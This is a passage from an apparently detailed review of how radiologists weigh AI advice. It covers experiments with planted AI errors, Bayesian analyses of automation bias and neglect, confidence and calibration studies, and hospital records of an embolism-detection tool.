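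On cancers that the software had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. On the software's false alarms, their specificity rose from 21 to 39 per cent. Experienced readers were therefore badly misled when the software failed to mark a cancer, but false marks did not mislead them on average.

Specificity may have risen because of how the software displayed suspicious regions. It marked any region that scored at least 10 out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy woman's mammogram with three marks that scored only between 10 and 35. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked something on it when reading alone, but only two did so with AI. The analysis counts such marks as false alarms, but readers may have taken the low scores to mean that the regions were probably harmless.

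Another explanation is that readers were more reluctant to call anything suspicious the second time. That would lower sensitivity and raise specificity, and because everyone read without AI first, the design can't fully exclude it. Eye tracking offers some evidence against it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the readers' eye movements changed only on mammograms where the software was wrong. On the missed cancers, they fixated on 0.44 points per second instead of 0.47, or about one fewer every half minute. This fits a slightly less thorough search, but the difference is very small compared with the 32-point fall in sensitivity.

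### Slightly wrong advice and language models

Software can also point to the right place but misjudge how suspicious it is. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment in which Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan shifted the AI's category by one step on 30 per cent of 200 mammograms. The six radiologists followed the altered advice in 65 of 180 cases (36 per cent) when they saw it before deciding. When they saw it afterwards, they changed a correct first reading to match it in 61 of 180 cases (34 per cent).

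Some of those 180 first readings must have been wrong, since the radiologists read only about 86 per cent of the unaltered cases correctly without AI. If they were equally accurate on the altered cases, they abandoned about 39 per cent of their correct readings, so *k*, the share of correct readings kept despite wrong advice, was around 0.61. The dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues kept 86 per cent of their correct readings. Advice that is wrong by one category may be easier to accept than a plainly different diagnosis, though the tasks differed in many other ways.

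Language models can supply a reason or an interpretation along with a score, and researchers have begun to test errors in such output. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents in Ankara 15 invented breast cases. GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2024, wrote the cases, and two radiologists checked them. Each case came with an AI estimate of cancer risk and a short interpretation. These had two versions, one that fitted the case and one that was deliberately wrong, with risk estimates at least 33 percentage points apart.

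Residents in their first three years chose the right management, such as a biopsy or a later scan, in 77 per cent of cases when the AI's estimate was correct and 45 per cent when it was wrong. For cancers, the figures were 92 and 48 per cent. Residents in their fourth or fifth year, who had completed a rotation in breast imaging, performed about equally well with correct and wrong estimates (91 and 89 per cent). The junior residents gave the wrong estimates a median confidence rating of 3 out of 5, so they often followed advice in which they had only moderate confidence.

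The residents read written descriptions of the findings instead of images, and could compare these descriptions directly with the estimate. The experiment therefore tests reasoning about findings rather than the ability to see them, and it does not measure how often a current model would be wrong. According to the company RT Medical, a South Korean study in the journal *Radiology* found a similar divide between subspecialised readers, who resisted a language model's well-written explanation for a wrong diagnosis, and other readers, who accepted it.

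### How much experience protects

| Experiment | Measure | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Fall in accuracy from right to wrong suggestion | 60 points | 37 points |
| Kim and colleagues | Fall in "certainly normal" ratings after a false mark | 40 points | None |
| Pesapane's experiment | Wrong advice followed when shown first | 42% | 30% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Fall in correct management with a wrong estimate | 32 points | 1 point |

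Experience protected radiologists against wrong AI advice in all four experiments, but the protection ranged from modest to almost complete. Part of this variation is chance, because the groups were small. Pesapane's had two radiologists each and Kim's had three. In Pesapane's experiment, the gap between 42 and 30 per cent amounts to seven decisions out of 60.

The kind of error probably also matters. An experienced neuroradiologist can recognise that a marked vessel is a harmless loop, and an advanced resident can see that a 10 per cent risk doesn't fit a description of an obvious cancer. Choosing between neighbouring BI-RADS categories depends more on judgement, so even an expert may have little reason to insist on their own choice. When the AI fails to mark an abnormality, the expert has no mark to check, and the sensitivity of the readers tested by Taib and colleagues fell by 32 points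 despite their long experience.

Readers who resist wrong advice may also resist correct advice. In a 2025 endoscopy study, *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16 per cent of cases. Non-experts were more likely than experts to correct a mistake after a correct suggestion. AuntMinnie reports that when radiologists used a language model to help diagnose brain MRI scans, accuracy also improved less for those with more experience. This could be because experts dismissed the help or had fewer mistakes to correct. In an experiment that reports only responses to wrong advice, either tendency would appear only to protect readers from error.

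### Experience as a stand-in for self-efficacy

Even if experience protects readers from wrong AI advice, this doesn't show that self-efficacy does, because skill could explain the difference just as well, as at the German hospital. A reader who recognises a vessel loop can reject a false mark without any general confidence in their ability. In the experiment by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, junior residents had fewer correct judgements to defend, since they assigned the right BI-RADS group in only 57 per cent of cases even when the AI's estimate was fitting, compared with 88 per cent for advanced residents.

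"Experience" also means different things in different studies. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), the more experienced group was residents with 7 to 12 months of breast imaging, who would count as beginners in almost any other study. The advanced residents in Ankara had more years of experience and a dedicated rotation, so either could explain their resistance.

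Years in the profession do not measure all of a radiologist's relevant experience. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (2023) treats recent practice in reading mammograms as a separate influence, because a radiologist who has just read many of them may work faster and more accurately. It also considers bad experiences with older detection software, which could make senior radiologists distrust AI. These radiologists might reject the output regardless of how they felt about their own ability.

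In Gaube and colleagues' first experiment, radiologists with more years of experience were more accurate overall, but neither experience nor any other personal characteristic significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice. Each radiologist received only two wrong suggestions, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the result is a reason not to treat accuracy and resistance to wrong advice as the same thing.

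Missing marks raise a more basic problem for the theory. Diagnostic self-efficacy is supposed to affect what radiologists do when the software contradicts them. But a reader who sees an unmarked mammogram, searches a little less carefully and never notices the cancer appears to agree with the software, so there is no contradiction to respond to. High self-efficacy could protect such a reader only by keeping their search as thorough as it would have been without AI, and neither the German case study nor its six propositions cover that.

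### Errors that are too frequent

The most common objection to these experiments is that no hospital would use software that was wrong so often. Gaube and colleagues gave wrong advice in a quarter of their cases, and Dratsch and colleagues did so in 30 per cent of their main set. The software had erred on nearly half the mammograms used by Taib and colleagues and on half the scans used by Kim and colleagues.

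The objection is right about total harm. If suggestions were correct for 95 per cent of mammograms, very experienced radiologists who responded as they did in the Dratsch experiment would read about 80 per cent of them correctly, rather than the 71 per cent implied by the experiment's error rate. *An additional set of eyes*, in Healthcare in Europe, reports a 2025 experiment without planted errors in which 12 radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI than without it. Pesapane's team presents its results as evidence of how advice can mislead, not how often it does in screening.

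The experiments may understate the danger of a single mistake by software that is nearly always right, because readers who notice frequent mistakes should become more cautious. Gaube and colleagues left wrong advice out of their second experiment partly because a mistake among only eight cases might have led participants to dismiss the adviser. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that people used to good performance may not notice when a software update makes it worse.

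AI errors that were not planted can also affect readers. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) compared second readers who read after an AI with those who read after a radiologist. The AI wrongly flagged 28.5 per cent of healthy women. After the second readers cleared some of them, 20.5 per cent of healthy women were still flagged, compared with 16.4 per cent when the first reader was a radiologist.

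### Test cases without patients

In an experiment, no patient is harmed if the reader is wrong. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that their online participants may have been less careful, or relied more on the advice, than they would have in a hospital. Disease is also far more common in test sets than in screening clinics. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024) raises the possibility that a reading list with more cancer than usual shifts the point at which a radiologist calls something suspicious.

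However, real consequences would not necessarily make people more independent of the AI. Two of the radiologists who worked with Kim and colleagues said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it. Hospitals also add time pressure. In an editorial on an earlier experiment with biased AI, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, Rohan Khera and colleagues argue that time pressure would probably make automation bias worse.

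By contrast, AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports a large screening trial in which radiologists recalled only 4.6 per cent of the women flagged by the AI alone, but 14.2 per cent of those flagged by a single radiologist. Among the women they recalled, cancer was much more common in the AI group (22 per cent against 3.4 per cent). In that setting, automation neglect looks like a greater risk than automation bias, at least for findings that only the software flagged.

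### Misleading claims about accuracy

Readers in these experiments often had good reason to believe the advice. The first ten suggestions in the Dratsch experiment were all correct, and Kim and colleagues showed readers five correct detections beforehand to build trust. As in the think-aloud experiments, some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be a sensible response to false information.

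*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) cites several experiments in which what people were told about detection software changed how much they over-relied on it. More honest descriptions of the AI might have reduced the harm from wrong advice, though perhaps also the benefit from correct advice.

False claims about accuracy can't explain every result. Both of Gaube and colleagues' experiments compared advice labelled as human with advice labelled as AI, and the second made identical accuracy claims for each. Hospitals can also have inaccurate expectations of their software, because an accuracy figure that was correct where the developer tested it may be wrong for other scanners and patients. A radiologist who trusts that figure is in much the same position as the participants, except that nobody has planted the errors or knows which cases they are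 in.

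## Experiments that measure confidence and accuracy

To judge whether a radiologist gave an AI output too much or too little weight, researchers need to know how much the output should have changed the radiologist's opinion. They therefore need the radiologist's own estimate from before seeing the output, as well as the decision made afterward.

### How far an output should move a reader

Bayes' rule is simplest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

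posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the reader's estimate of the odds of disease before seeing the software's output, and the posterior odds are the estimate after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is the rate at which the software gives this output for patients with the disease, divided by the rate for patients without it.

Suppose a radiologist has looked at a scan and thinks disease 30 per cent likely, so the prior odds are 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The software has a sensitivity of 50 per cent and a specificity of 92 per cent, close to the figures for single brain regions in the 2016 evaluation of e-ASPECTS. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of 50/8, or 6.25, and raises the odds to about 2.7, a probability of 73 per cent. If the software flags nothing, the likelihood ratio is 50/92, or 0.54, and the probability falls only to 19 per cent.

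Radiologists should therefore treat the two outputs differently. This radiologist leaned towards "no disease" and should change their mind after a flag. A colleague who thought disease 70 per cent likely should still think it more likely than not (56 per cent) if the software flags nothing. A radiologist who habitually accepts, or habitually rejects, outputs that contradict their reading would be wrong in one of these situations.

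The calculation assumes that the software's errors are unrelated to the radiologist's. Strictly, the likelihood ratio should come only from patients whose scans gave the radiologist the same impression. Suppose a faint shadow led the radiologist to say 30 per cent, and the software reacts to such shadows too. Among patients with a similar shadow, it might flag 60 per cent of those with the disease and 40 per cent of those without. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.5, and a flag raises the probability from 30 to 39 per cent instead of 73, because the flag mostly reflects evidence the radiologist has already taken into account. If the software flagged every such shadow, a flag would not change the probability at all.

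### Radiologists who gave probabilities

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) compared what radiologists did with what they would have done if they had followed Bayes' rule. Their 227 participants, most of whom worked for companies that read scans remotely, assessed chest X-rays from 324 former Stanford patients. For each possible finding, they set a slider to the probability that it was present and said whether it called for treatment or follow-up.

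Participants saw either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had used. The AI was CheXpert, an academic model from 2019, so the results don't show how accurate current software is. Participants saw 50 example outputs and had to pass a comprehension test before they began.

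The experiment had three designs. In the first, 159 radiologists read X-rays of different patients under each condition. In the second, 33 radiologists at a Vietnamese hospital group read X-rays of the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same X-ray. In the third, the remaining 35 radiologists read X-rays of 50 patients without AI and then again with it. The last two designs show how each radiologist's estimate for the same patient changed between conditions.

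Many chest findings have no definitive test, so five experienced chest radiologists supplied the reference diagnosis. A finding counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50 per cent. "Accuracy" here means agreement with that panel, which could be wrong.

The AI separated patients with and without a finding better than 78 per cent of the radiologists did. When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, their own estimates moved about 18 per cent closer to those probabilities but were no more accurate on average. Clinical history, by contrast, brought their estimates 4 per cent closer to the panel's answer.

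Gains and losses in radiologists' accuracy cancelled out on average. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI gave a finding a very low probability, and less accurate when it gave a middling one. AI also improved the accuracy of radiologists who had been unsure without it and reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident that a finding was absent.

The result for confident radiologists is harder to interpret. A radiologist who gives a probability of 50 per cent is far from the correct answer, whether it is yes or no, so a second reading will probably bring them closer on average, whereas one who gives 2 per cent, and is usually right, has little room to improve. Part of this pattern might therefore appear on any second reading. Grouping the cases by the AI's probability avoids the problem, because that probability does not depend on a radiologist's first reading.

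### Too little weight, and evidence counted twice

To explain the pattern, Agarwal and colleagues used a version of Bayes' rule that allows people to give evidence the wrong weight:

log(reported odds) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI output) + *d* × log(own odds)

The weight *b* applies to the AI's evidence and *d* to the radiologist's own. A radiologist who follows Bayes' rule has *b* = *d* = 1 and uses a likelihood ratio that accounts for the overlap between the two sources of evidence. The paper defines automation neglect as *b* < *d* and automation bias as *b* > *d*. This definition of automation bias is narrower than the usual one because it concerns only relative weights.

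In the best-fitting model, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88. The radiologist in the earlier example, starting at 30 per cent, would rise to about 43 per cent after a flag instead of 73, and would fall to 29 per cent without a flag instead of 19. Such a reader would rarely change a diagnosis because of the software.

Underweighting alone cannot explain why some estimates got worse. If *d* is 1 and *b* is below 1, the reader adjusts the estimate in the right direction but not far enough, so Bayes' rule would also have changed any decision that the reader changes. Agarwal and colleagues also found that radiologists treated the AI's output as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. They call this error signal dependence neglect.

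A radiologist can give the AI too little weight and still overreact to it by ignoring that both may be responding to the same shadow. In the earlier example, when they did respond to the same shadow, the correct probability after a flag was 39 per cent. A radiologist with the estimated weights who ignores this overlap goes to 43 per cent. If the flag adds nothing new, the correct probability stays at 30 per cent and the overreaction is larger.

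Radiologists who ignore the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own can even revise their estimate in the wrong direction. If 10 per cent of patients have a finding and the AI gives a probability of 30 per cent, the output taken alone is evidence for the finding. But if the radiologist has noticed a shadow for which the AI usually gives a much higher probability when the finding is real, an output of 30 per cent is evidence against it.

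| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of assessments | Change in distance from the panel's answer with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, but not too far | 25.1% | 9.5 points closer |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | 3.2 points further away |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | 4.2 points further away |

Weighted by each group's share, these changes sum to almost zero, which is consistent with the lack of an average benefit. A reader who combined the evidence correctly would have moved closer to the panel's answer in all three groups, by 8.5 points in the third.

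Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. This does not fit another explanation that Agarwal and colleagues considered, that fear of liability made radiologists willing to add findings but not to rule them out.

The two errors are less certain than the main results because the researchers did not register the model in advance and had to infer what each radiologist had seen from the probabilities the radiologist gave without AI. Those probabilities may not capture everything the radiologist saw. The researchers also leave open whether participants reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of how the AI worked. The estimates are stable, however. The November 2025 revision of the earlier version, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), estimated the likelihood ratio with a different statistical method and gave almost the same weights,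 0.26 and 0.87.

Primary care physicians made both errors in another experiment, *AI adoption by human experts*. The researchers presented the same diagnostic signal either as an AI prediction or as the result of a dipstick test, with the same stated accuracy. Physicians changed their estimates 41 per cent less when the signal was labelled as AI, and about a third largely ignored it. When they saw the AI's signal together with a redundant one, they counted the shared information twice. An AI label did not make radiologists follow advice less in the experiments by Gaube and colleagues, so the label's effect may depend on the task or on what people compare the AI with.

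AI can also change how radiologists use their own evidence. In the Agarwal experiment, adding AI did not detectably change the average benefit of clinical history. But *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, a working paper on a chest X-ray experiment, separately analyzes the cases in which the history should matter most. Without AI, the history helped radiologists most in those cases. When they also saw the AI's prediction, their assessments in those cases moved further from the best available answer. For instance, a radiologist might give less attention to a persistent cough after seeing the AI's numerical prediction for the X-ray.

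### What the errors imply for assigning cases

If readers used the AI's evidence well, seeing it would never make their readings worse on average, and the only reason to have the AI read alone would be the cost of the readers' time. Agarwal and colleagues used these readers' actual behavior to compare the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with AI for each AI output, counting the radiologist's time as a $10 cost.

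Whether the AI, the radiologist or both should decide a case depends on the cost of missing a finding. In the calculation for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss costs a great deal, radiologists should take part in about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's output. Having a radiologist work with the AI was rarely the best choice, because the AI did better alone when it was confident and the radiologist did better alone when it wasn't.

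This is a calculation, not a trial of such a system. It treats one finding at a time, although a radiologist checks an X-ray for many. Radiologists might also read differently if they knew they received only the cases that were difficult for the AI.

### Whether experience or skill predicts benefit

In 2024, Yu and colleagues used the experiment's public data to study which radiologists benefit from AI, analysing 140 of them on 15 findings. Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?* reports that AI improved some radiologists' performance and worsened others'. Years of experience, subspecialty, familiarity with AI and accuracy without AI did not reliably predict who would benefit.

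The result for accuracy is surprising, since weaker readers have more mistakes to correct. Part of the explanation is regression to the mean. A radiologist who scores poorly on the unaided cases through bad luck will probably do better on the next set, with or without AI. Counting that gain as a benefit of AI would exaggerate how much AI helps weak readers. Yu and colleagues avoided this error by measuring skill and improvement on separate cases.

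The finding about experience is consistent with the experiments in which experienced readers resisted planted errors. If experienced readers also reject more correct advice, the two effects could cancel out in the average benefit.

### Ability and calibration together

In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) asked whether calibration could explain what skill alone did not. The idea came from a 2026 experiment by Caplin and colleagues, including Martin. Volunteers recruited through Prolific estimated from photographs the probability that each person was over 21. The less accurate volunteers gained more from AI. Among equally accurate volunteers, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more.

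Martin looked for the same pattern among all 227 radiologists. If a radiologist gives a finding the probability *p*, the implied diagnosis is "present" when *p* is above 0.5 and "absent" otherwise. Confidence is the probability of the diagnosis chosen, so it is the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. Someone who gives a rib fracture a probability of 5 per cent is 95 per cent confident that there is none. Both traits come from readings without AI:

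ability = average accuracy

calibration = −|average confidence − average accuracy|

The best possible calibration score is 0. For each patient, Martin calculated both traits from the radiologist's other patients, so that one unlucky reading could not both lower the ability score and inflate the apparent gain.

If three radiologists are each right in 90 per cent of their assessments, one who is 91 per cent confident on average scores −1 percentage point for calibration, and one who is 98 per cent confident scores −8. The third, who is 82 per cent confident, also scores −8, because the score depends only on the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy.

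Average accuracy was 90.09 per cent without AI and 90.61 per cent with it, a gain of 0.52 points. Both figures are much higher than in Agarwal and colleagues' study, where 73 per cent of follow-up decisions on two broad findings were correct. Martin included 15 findings, some of which were probably absent from most X-rays and therefore easy to get right.

A radiologist whose ability was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how much people typically differ from the average) gained 0.685 points less from AI than one with the same calibration, while a radiologist whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained 0.493 points more than one with the same ability.

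These estimates imply that a reader one standard deviation below average in ability and one above in calibration would gain about 1.7 points (0.52 + 0.685 + 0.493), while a reader with the opposite profile would lose about 0.7 points. The less able reader makes more mistakes that the AI can correct and has a better idea of how often they make them.

Such readers are uncommon, however. When each trait was analyzed separately, calibration had no association with improvement (−0.009 points), and ability's association was half as large as in the joint analysis. The difference between the separate and joint estimates implies a correlation of roughly 0.7 between the two traits, so skilled radiologists also tended to be well calibrated. For most radiologists, the two associations therefore largely offset each other. A reader one standard deviation above average on both traits would gain about 0.3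 points, and a reader one standard deviation below average on both would gain about 0.7.

| Sample | Ability (points) | *p* | Calibration (points) | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 227 radiologists | −0.685 | 0.005 | 0.493 | 0.026 |
| Different patients with and without AI (159) | −0.748 | 0.061 | 0.481 | 0.174 |
| Same patients, readings weeks apart (33) | −0.412 | 0.004 | 0.153 | 0.302 |
| Same patients, AI always second (35) | −0.697 | 0.052 | 0.812 | 0.009 |

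All the estimates point in the same direction, but several are not individually significant. Calibration reached significance only in the smaller group that always saw the AI on a second reading. The overall calibration result also depends somewhat on the method, since the *p*-value rose to 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, when Martin weighted every radiologist equally. He did not preregister the analysis.

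In a check that matters more for the theory about self-efficacy, Martin kept the direction of the gap between confidence and accuracy. More overconfident radiologists seemed to gain less from AI, but the association was not significant (−0.343 points, *p* = 0.12). The data are compatible with a gain nearly 0.8 points smaller per standard deviation, and with no difference. The study therefore does not show whether overconfidence or self-doubt limits the benefit of AI.

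Martin also tried a finer measure of calibration, grouping similar probabilities and checking how often the finding was present in each group. This measure was not significantly associated with improvement either (0.363 points, *p* = 0.24). The main score compares only averages, so a radiologist who is equally sure of every reading can still get a perfect score.

### Confidence at the moment of disagreement

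An experiment without radiologists shows more clearly how confidence affects a person's response to a single disagreement with AI. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 master's students in science and technology a series of visual puzzles. The students chose an answer, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own.

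Students were less likely to adopt a conflicting answer from the AI when they were more confident in their initial answer. Each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.45 to 0.75). They adopted it in 82 per cent of disagreements at the lowest confidence level and 36 per cent at the highest.

This result is expected, but it does not show that the confident students were right to resist. Overall, the students got only 37 per cent of their first answers right, although their average confidence was 3.66 out of 5. Cohen and colleagues also chose this analysis after the experiment, and 27 students solving puzzles may differ from radiologists in many ways.

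In that experiment, researchers only observed how confident people were. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) describes an earlier experiment, outside medicine, that tried to improve people's calibration before they saw the AI's advice. Participants in the calibration group were more likely to side with whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. Their final accuracy was higher than both their initial accuracy and the AI's 75 per cent. The comparison group did not outperform the AI before or after seeing its advice.

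This is better evidence that calibration affects reliance, but the calibration group was already more accurate, at 78 per cent, before it received the AI's advice. Some of its final advantage may therefore have come from better first answers rather than better use of the AI.

### Confidence in reading brain tumours

AI may also change how well confidence matches accuracy. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2025), 11 British consultant radiologists predicted whether a tumour would light up on MRI after an injection of contrast medium, using only images taken before the injection. Each radiologist assessed 100 patients with and without an AI model's prediction, and rated their confidence out of 10.

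Average accuracy rose from 69.8 to 74.3 per cent with AI. Confidence also became a better guide to accuracy. Each extra point on the confidence scale went with 5.1 percentage points more accuracy without AI and 10.5 with it, compared with 10 if confidence matched accuracy perfectly. Radiologists were more confident when they were right (7.61 with AI, 7.09 without) and slightly less confident when they were wrong (6.12 with AI, 6.39 without).

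Ruffle and colleagues interpret this as an improvement in metacognition, but there is a simpler explanation. Suppose a radiologist is right in 70 per cent of cases and equally confident in every reading, while the AI is right in 82 per cent, close to the model's accuracy in the study. If their errors are unrelated, the radiologist is right 91 per cent of the time when they agree and only 34 per cent of the time when they disagree.

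This radiologist would become much better calibrated by feeling surer when the AI confirmed a reading and less sure when it contradicted one, without learning anything about their own weaknesses. The improvement might disappear as soon as the AI was switched off, and it would shrink if the AI and the radiologist made the same mistakes.

The radiologists still used the AI less than its accuracy warranted. The model alone was correct for 82.4 per cent of patients, so always following it would have been eight percentage points more accurate than the average radiologist with AI. A radiologist cannot know this in advance, but the gap resembles the automation neglect in the chest X-ray experiment.

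Ruffle and colleagues argue that their results challenge Yu and colleagues' finding about experience. In their study, more experienced radiologists were significantly more accurate with AI (*p* < 0.05) but not without it (*p* = 0.23). Ruffle and colleagues suggest that experience matters more for difficult, specialised tasks like theirs than for ordinary chest X-rays.

Experienced radiologists may have improved more with AI, but separate tests of accuracy with and without it do not establish that they did. An association between experience and accuracy can be significant in one condition and not in the other even when the two associations hardly differ, especially with 11 people.

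### Confidence in a case and belief in oneself

These researchers measured confidence in particular answers, but none of them asked radiologists how capable they believed themselves to be. Confidence in an answer also varies with the difficulty of the case, so the odds ratio of 0.58 could arise even if all 27 students thought equally highly of their own ability.

Averaging confidence over many cases, as Martin did, removes some of this variation and comes closer to measuring self-efficacy. But the average also depends on how people use the scale, since one radiologist may say 99 per cent where another who feels just as sure says 90. It depends on the choice of findings too, because a radiologist can be sure that most patients have no rib fracture and still doubt their ability to spot a faint one. Bandura's method of asking about tasks of graded difficulty would separate these two kinds of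 confidence.

When radiologists in the brain-tumour study worked without AI, years of experience explained about half of the differences in their average confidence but only 16 per cent of the differences in their accuracy. The association with accuracy could easily be due to chance. Confidence may therefore grow faster than skill as radiologists gain experience. If self-efficacy does too, senior radiologists would be harder to persuade without a matching drop in how often they are wrong. The study included only eleven radiologists, too few to show that this happens.

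The chest X-ray experiment allows a more direct test of the theory, because Agarwal and colleagues also estimated *b* and *d* for each radiologist. If diagnostic self-efficacy leads people to hold to their own readings, radiologists who score higher on it should have a lower *b* relative to *d*. The individual weights varied, and self-efficacy might explain some of that variation. But the weights centred close to the overall estimates, so the typical radiologist gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight. Unless nearly all the radiologists had high self-efficacy, something else must account for much of this neglect.

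## Records from AI systems in clinical use

In laboratory experiments, radiologists gave AI too little weight, but no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Hospital records come from actual patient care and cover far more patients. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, which Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham, Chenhao Tan and Alexander Zentefis published in January 2026, analyses 117,063 CT scans from one American hospital system. Doctors ordered the scans to check for a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. The scans date from May 2012 to August 2024, and 389 radiologists signed the reports.

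Eight sites introduced the same AI software between August 2019 and July 2022. It classifies each scan as showing a clot or not. A positive output moves the scan to the top of the queue and displays an orange alert, with a preview of the suspicious slice and a heat map. The researchers had the AI's output for 53,880 scans.

In 99.7 per cent of cases, the typical radiologist had opened the scan before the alert arrived, so the alert usually came during the reading. The records contain the diagnosis in the signed report but not what the radiologist thought before the alert. If a radiologist overlooked a clot, saw the alert and added the clot to the report, the records show agreement, just as they would if the radiologist had found it alone, so nobody can use the records to calculate how often radiologists kept a correct reading or changed a wrong one. A resident or fellow may also have interpreted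 the scan first, so the diagnosis is not always one person's response to the software.

### Agreement when clots are uncommon

On average, radiologists agreed with 84 per cent of the AI's positive outputs and 97 per cent of its negative ones. The paper concludes that they accept negative outputs more readily, but most of these patients had no clot, which alone could produce the gap.

| | Radiologist reports a clot | Radiologist reports no clot |
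|---|---|---|
| AI detects a clot | 8.9% of scans | 1.7% |
| AI detects no clot | 1.6% | 87.8% |

The two kinds of disagreement were about equally common. Rejected positives make up a large share of the AI's positive outputs only because there are few positive outputs. The same gap appears, for the same reason, when the comparison starts from the radiologists' diagnoses. The AI's outputs matched 85 per cent of the diagnoses in which radiologists found a clot and 98 per cent of those in which they did not.

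Agreement also doesn't show that a reading is accurate, since a radiologist who copied every output would agree with the software even when it was wrong. High agreement is compatible with the automation neglect found in the laboratory, because radiologists who ignored the software completely would still agree with it about every clot that both found.

### Differences between radiologists

The share of the AI's positive outputs that individual radiologists rejected ranged from nearly none to half or more. In the first year, the 5 per cent of radiologists who disagreed most with the AI rejected at least 65 per cent of its positive outputs. That minimum fell to 30 per cent by year two, then rose to about 50 per cent by year five. The median radiologist rejected about 20 per cent in the first year and none by the fifth.

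Chance probably explains part of this spread, because many radiologists saw very few positive outputs. In one comparison of 169 radiologists, the less active half read only about 1,920 scans in total. At the average rate of positive outputs, they would have seen two or three each. If every radiologist had the same 16 per cent chance of rejecting a positive output, about 7 per cent of those who saw three would still reject at least two.

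Women rejected 11.6 per cent of positive outputs and men 18.0 per cent (*p* = 0.037). The comparison involves 45 women and 101 men and does not adjust for where they worked or which patients they saw. It is also one of several comparisons, so the difference may not hold elsewhere. The researchers did not measure self-efficacy, so the comparison cannot show whether it explains the difference.

Experience had no clear relation to agreement. The most experienced quarter of radiologists, who had left medical school at least 21 years earlier, agreed with 80.6 per cent of positive outputs, and the least experienced quarter with 83.4 per cent. Agreement fell by an estimated 0.18 percentage points per year (*p* = 0.24). Over 20 years, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 2, so experienced radiologists may be somewhat more likely to reject a positive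 output. The comparison covers only radiologists qualified to sign reports, whereas many of the readers most misled by wrong advice in the experiments with planted errors were still in training.

### Ignoring alerts and checking them

The software recorded when radiologists moved the cursor over an alert to see the AI's evidence. The researchers divided 153 radiologists into four groups by how often they did this.

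| Share of alerts viewed | Agreement with positive outputs |
|---|---|
| 8% | 80.9% |
| 18% | 87.7% |
| 26% | 90.9% |
| 45% | 80.8% |

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* suggests that radiologists who rarely look at the alerts may disagree with the software because they rely on their own judgement, while those who look often may find reasons to reject what it has marked. This is plausible, and it would mean that a hospital could not tell from override rates alone whether a radiologist was ignoring the software or checking it closely. The two habits could also have very different results for patients, because a radiologist who has examined a mark can better judge whether it is wrong.

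Those who rarely viewed alerts may loosely resemble the German radiologists in the interview studies who deflected or abandoned their stroke software. Those who viewed many may resemble the German radiologists who came to use it intensively, or the chest radiologists at Urbanside. The third group, which looked at a quarter of the alerts and agreed the most, has no obvious counterpart in the German case study. These radiologists may have known when an alert was worth checking, or they may have accepted too much.

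But viewing an alert is a poor measure of attention. A radiologist who has already found the clot doesn't need to view the alert, while one who doubts the alert has good reason to, so disagreement may lead to viewing as well as result from it. The software also recorded every view as lasting exactly one minute, so the records do not show how long anyone looked. Close checking should take time, but the typical radiologist finished the report 17.0 minutes after an alert they had viewed and 18.2 minutes after one they had not. A better test would check whether the same radiologist rejects a larger share of the alerts they view than of those they don't.

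### Learning or automation bias

Radiologists rejected nearly 30 per cent of positive outputs in the first year and about 12 per cent by the second, after which the rate levelled off. They disagreed with between 2 and 3 per cent of negative outputs throughout.

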